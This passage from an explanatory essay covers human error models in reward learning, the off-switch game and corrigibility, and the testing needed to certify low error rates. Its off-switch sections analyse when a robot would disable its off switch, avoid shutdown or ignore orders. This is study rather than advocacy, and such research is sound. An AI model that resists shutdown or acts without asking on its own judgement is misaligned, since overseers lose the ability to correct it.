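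The 2024 paper also proves that small changes in behaviour can correspond to large changes in the inferred reward. With β = 1, a person who prefers option a to option b by 0.001 chooses option a 50.025% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.975% of the time, so the learner could easily confuse them. Confusing them is the largest possible error on Skalse and Abate's measure, although acting on the wrong preference here would lose almost nothing. The error would matter more if the learner applied the inferred reward where the stakes were higher.

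### Do better models of people give better results?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they begin with a negative result. For any finite set of observed actions in a task with continuous actions, they construct a hypothetical person who is almost identical to the learner's model but has a very different reward function.

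In their illustration, an action is any number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether the person prefers low or high numbers. The learner observes a single action, say 0.9, and infers a high θ. But suppose a quirk makes people with θ below 0.001 a billion times as likely to choose a number in a tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is a trillionth wide, they still land in it only about once in 1,000 choices, so the learner's model describes them well on average, even though the one action it observed was strong evidence for a very low θ.

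Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because the quirk has to coincide exactly with the data. Their main theorem rules it out by assuming that people's choices respond smoothly to their preferences, in a technical sense called strong log-concavity. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this assumption,

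expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between person and model,

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the model's error then halves the bound.

The bound can still be very large. If the only mistake is the discount rate, Hong and colleagues limit the divergence to

2nR × (error in γ) / ((1 − assumed γ)(1 − true γ)),

where n is the number of actions and R the largest reward. With four actions, R = 1, an assumed γ of 0.99 and a true one of 0.98, the limit is 400. Two models with a divergence of even 10 would have almost nothing in common, so this is no guarantee.

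Their experiments are more encouraging. In grid mazes and a lunar landing game, they simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over events, and small errors in the model of these people led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten real people playing the landing game. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of the goal steadily improved as the researchers moved its model of the players from near-perfect play towards a program trained to imitate them.

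In the landing game, however, the learner had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which most real problems don't have, and leave open whether log-concavity usually holds. They also criticise measuring error by the distance between parameters or rewards, because two tiny reward functions can be very close and still rank everything in opposite orders. The results are compatible if they differ because of the number of possible goals. An approximate model of a person may be enough to tell which of a few known goals they have, but it gives no such assurance when the goal could be almost anything.

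### When a wrong model is worse than none

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) separated the harm done by a person's biases from the harm done by ignoring those biases. They simulated people with eight types of irrationality, including random errors, optimism, short-sightedness and loss aversion. Simulation was necessary because nobody knows a real person's true reward function to compare the learner's answer with.

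When the learner had a correct model of the person's bias, irrationality often helped. In small random environments, every type of irrationality except loss aversion had some setting that revealed more about the person's goals than perfect rationality did. A driving task with four possible reward functions shows why. A simulated driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, while one who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, depending on how much the reward function valued speed. Observing the short-sighted driver reduced the learner's uncertainty about the reward function by 0.70, from a starting value of ln 4 (about 1.39), while observing the far-sighted driver reduced it by only 0.004.

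Treating biased people as Boltzmann advisors did far more damage than the biases themselves, and could leave the learner worse off than if it had ignored the demonstrations. For example, a short-sighted person in a maze walks to a small nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away. The learner assumes the person considered both rewards and concludes that the distant one is worth little. More data can make this worse. If a learner starts with even odds between two goals, misreading enough choices may lower the probability it gives the true goal from 50% to 1%.

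In Chan and colleagues' simulations, the learner often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength than when it assumed the Boltzmann model. It also did better than with the Boltzmann model when it mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. This supports modelling known biases even if the details are uncertain, but each simulation included only one bias, and real people have many at once.

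### Choices between two answers

Developers of language models often use the Bradley–Terry rule to learn from people's choices between two answers. It gives each answer a score r and assumes

p(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with β built into the scale of the scores. Designers can test it because it requires the odds to multiply, as in Pitis's argument. If people prefer A to B three times out of four, and B to C equally often, they should prefer A to C at odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time.

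Suppose instead that people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed for their raters. They would then prefer A to C 88% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from the 90% that the Bradley–Terry rule predicts. For answers five such steps apart, though, the Bradley–Terry rule predicts that people choose the worse one 0.4% of the time, while the model with random answers predicts 5%. A test of the error model should therefore include pairs in which one answer is obviously better.

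Ignoring people's random choices dangerously understates how bad a disastrous answer is. People will accidentally choose even the most disastrous answer over a good one 5% of the time. The Bradley–Terry rule then puts the difference in score at ln 19, or about 2.9, while a single step is ln 3, or about 1.1. A system that maximized its expected score would accept up to a 37% chance of giving the disastrous answer in order to improve an ordinary answer by one step. Christiano and colleagues' correction avoids this if its assumed 10% rate of random choices is right.

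### When should a machine accept being switched off?

The error model also affects whether a machine has reason to let people overrule it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It has an action in mind and can do one of three things:

- take the action without asking, for instance by disabling its off switch;
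- propose the action and let the human either allow it or switch the robot off;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. Acting without asking is worth 9 − 1 = 8 on average. If the human knows the action's value and always decides correctly, proposing it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the human blocks the harmful cases. If the human errs with probability ε in either case, proposing it is worth

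0.9 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.1 × ε × 10 = 9 − 10ε.

This is more than 8 only if ε is below 0.1. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should ask only if the human is wrong less often than its own best guess is. A robot that is 99% sure of its guess will defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and that it strictly gains if it thinks its planned action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of the action's value has no reason to defer to anyone who might err. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch.

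A human who errs is assumed to follow the Boltzmann model. The table shows that this choice of model matters. It compares stakes of ±10 and ±100, with the robot 90% sure of the action in both cases. The gain is the value of asking the human minus the value of acting alone.

| Advisor | Errs at ±10 | Gain from asking at ±10 | Errs at ±100 | Gain from asking at ±100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann (β = 0.1) | 27% | −1.7 | 0.005% | +10 |
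| Epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.03) | 1.5% | +0.85 | 1.5% | +8.5 |
| Epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.54) | 27% | −1.7 | 27% | −17 |

The first and last advisors have the same error rate at low stakes. A robot that had watched either of them make only low-stakes decisions couldn't tell them apart, but when the stakes rise it should defer to the first and ignore the last. If it wrongly assumed that the first advisor's error rate was constant, it would disable its off switch when that advisor's judgement had become almost perfect.

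Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, allow any pattern of errors and any belief about the action's value. Blocking a good action and allowing a bad one can then have different probabilities. If the human blocks good actions with probability f and allows bad ones with probability m, proposing the action in the example is worth 9 − 9f − m. The robot should ask if

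9f + m < 1.

In this example, good actions are nine times as common as bad ones, so unnecessary vetoes do most of the harm. A human who blocks more than 11% of good actions isn't worth asking, even if they catch every bad one. The testers in Anthropic's approval study missed 86% of dangerous commands, but they would still be worth asking if they blocked fewer than 1.6% of good actions.

Large possible losses give the robot a reason to ask even when it is confident that an action is good. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.999 and −1,000 otherwise. Asking is worthwhile if the human errs less than 9% of the time, because the loss, though rare, is large enough to lower the action's average value by 1.

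### If the robot misjudges itself

In these calculations, the robot's beliefs about the action are correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a robot whose code may contain a mistake. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 in half of cases and −50 in the other half. The human knows which case applies and can give orders. But there is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the robot value the −50 outcome at +54.

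A faulty robot always takes the risky action, whatever the human orders. It causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average, which outweighs everything it can gain in the other cases. An off switch that the robot can ignore doesn't help, because the robot still expects to do better by carrying on. Uncertainty doesn't help either, because the robot considers the risky action better in both cases.

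If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the off switch, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which gives an average value of 0.9. But if there is a way to avoid the switch, a faulty robot takes it. Carey's robot assumes an epsilon-greedy human who slips less than 1% of the time and so might press the switch by accident. Carey also tries rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward makes even a sound robot switch itself off, and a reward that exactly compensates the robot for shutting down fails if avoiding the switch brings any small benefit. He concludes that shutdown should depend on one small, verified part of the program instead of on all of the robot's beliefs being right.

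Missing information can have the same effect as a programming error. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds that a robot is less obedient than it should be if its model leaves out something people care about, and more obedient if the model includes irrelevant features. It is therefore safer to give the robot a model that is too complex than one that is too simple.

Later work has found more reasons why a robot might not defer:

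- The human may lack information. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a robot can have reason to avoid shutdown even if the human is rational and wants the same thing. For example, the robot may have seen a test result that would have changed the human's mind.
- The robot may not value learning, or may doubt that the human's response will reveal what people really want, as Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues.
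- The robot may be too sure of itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is not fully rational, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

Like Kosoy's result, some other positive results depend on the probability of a particular error being exactly zero. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot of this type will shut down when it should, but the proof assumes, among other things, that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

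Designers could instead make obedience independent of the robot's model of the human. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can make an agent accept correction in every environment that includes a shutdown action and a way to tamper with rewards. It proposes several rewards in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after satisfying the safety goals, including shutdown.

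Unconditional obedience can lower the expected payoff when the human errs often. With the 27% error rate from the table and stakes of ±10, asking has an expected value of 6.3, compared with 8 for acting alone. But the figure of 8 assumes the robot is right that such actions are good 90% of the time. If they are good less than 73% of the time, obeying the human is better. The case for obedience therefore depends more on the possibility that the robot may be overconfident than on the human being reliable.

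### Telling goals from errors

A designer who wants to replace an assumed error model with a measured one first has to decide which actions are errors. Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), argue that behaviour alone can't settle this. The Boltzmann formula makes the problem easy to see. It depends only on the product of β and the loss c, and

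β × c = (−β) × (−c).

An advisor who wants to avoid the trap and usually succeeds therefore behaves exactly like one who wants to fall into it and usually fails. A third advisor might have no goals, only habits that produce the same actions. Observation cannot distinguish the three, because they act the same way in every situation.

Preferring the simplest explanation that fits the behaviour, a principle known as Occam's razor, doesn't help here, because reversing both signs makes the description hardly any longer. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) summarises the result as an impossibility theorem for learners that infer goals and errors together from a single stream of behaviour while favouring simple explanations. Such learners always have degenerate solutions available.

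The learner in the first section had the same problem when it couldn't tell a sound advisor from one who had the two actions reversed.

Even modest assumptions can rule out the most absurd explanations. Anyone designing a learner for a chemical plant knows that the technicians don't want an explosion, and that is enough to fix the sign of β. But if a technician puts off maintenance, the learner still can't distinguish laziness from a sensible judgement that the work can wait.

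A designer can also test advisors on tasks with known answers and assume that they err in similar ways elsewhere. In 2019, Rohin Shah and three colleagues tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations, using a neural network that learned how a person plans. Skalse and Abate report that Shah's team learned the biases and the rewards in separate steps and met significant practical difficulties. According to Hong and colleagues, the team concluded that such learning is difficult without prior knowledge. Chan and colleagues note that the method improved very little on assuming a Boltzmann advisor. Shah's team attributed this to the network planning less reliably than an exact method.

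### Predicting people with a language model

Researchers now have far more data on human choices. Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues published in 2025, is a version of the language model Llama 3.1 70B trained further on data from psychology experiments. According to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a comment on Centaur by Pirolli and others, the dataset contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks, and Centaur outperformed the best specialised model for every task. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also accepts that Centaur predicts people's decisions remarkably well, but questions its use as a theory of the mind.

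Pirolli and his co-authors object that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition. That may not matter to a designer who only wants to know how often an advisor will press the wrong button. But Centaur is trained on records of what people chose, and predicting those choices doesn't show which were mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains and the designer still has to supply the right answers.

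Even with the right answers, we can learn little about rare errors from the data. Ten million choices spread evenly over 160 tasks come to about 62,500 per task. If nobody made a certain error in 62,500 choices, its true rate could still be as high as one in 21,000. The participants were also doing laboratory tasks, where a mistake harms nobody.

### Three million trials without an error

Suppose a designer watches an advisor make n independent decisions and sees no fatal error. If the true rate of fatal errors is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, the designer needs this chance to be at most 5%, which requires

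n ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p.

For a rate of one in a million, that is about three million decisions. The table assumes the advisor makes 100 decisions a day, 250 days a year.

| Fatal error rate to rule out | Decisions without a fatal error | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 14 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 120 years |
| 1 in 4.6 million | 13.8 million | 550 years |

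The last row gives the rate that a modified version of Kosoy's safety check would require in the earlier example with ten hypotheses. Her theorem assumes a rate of exactly zero, which no finite test can establish.

An advisor who is only just good enough will almost certainly fail the test. Someone with a fatal error rate of exactly one in a million has a 5% chance of making three million decisions without a fatal error. To have a 90% chance of passing, they would need a rate of about one in 28 million. If the designer allows one fatal error during the test, the number of decisions required rises to about 4.7 million.

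Sharing the work among 100 people reduces the time to just over a year, but the result then applies only to the group's average, and one person could be far more dangerous than the rest. Dependence between errors is an even bigger obstacle. Suppose an advisor is either fine all day or wrong all day, and one day in a million is bad. The designer would then need three million good days, or 12,000 years, because 100 decisions on the same day provide no more evidence than one.

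Testing only dangerous situations is much faster. If one decision in 1,000 offers a chance to make a fatal error, the designer only needs to show that the advisor fails in fewer than one in 1,000 of those decisions, which takes about 3,000 trials. But the baggage-screening experiments found that people notice dangers more reliably when dangers are common, so an advisor may do better in the test than at work. The designer also has to know in advance which situations are dangerous.

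Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards to find how often both fail assumes that their failures are independent, which Butler and Finelli argued no experiment can justify for highly reliable software. If each safeguard fails once in 1,000 times, about 3,000 trials are enough to test each one, but confirming a combined rate of one in a million directly would again take three million trials.

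Extrapolating from small errors takes even less effort, but it relies on the noise model that the designer wanted to check. Models that predict the same rate of minor mistakes can predict very different rates of serious ones.

Refuting a noise model takes far less data than certifying a low error rate. The Boltzmann advisor described earlier, who errs 10% of the time, should err only once in 3.5 billion times when the stakes rise tenfold. A single error in 100 trials at the higher stakes would be enough to reject the model, but 100 trials without an error would show only that the advisor's error rate at those stakes was probably below 3%.
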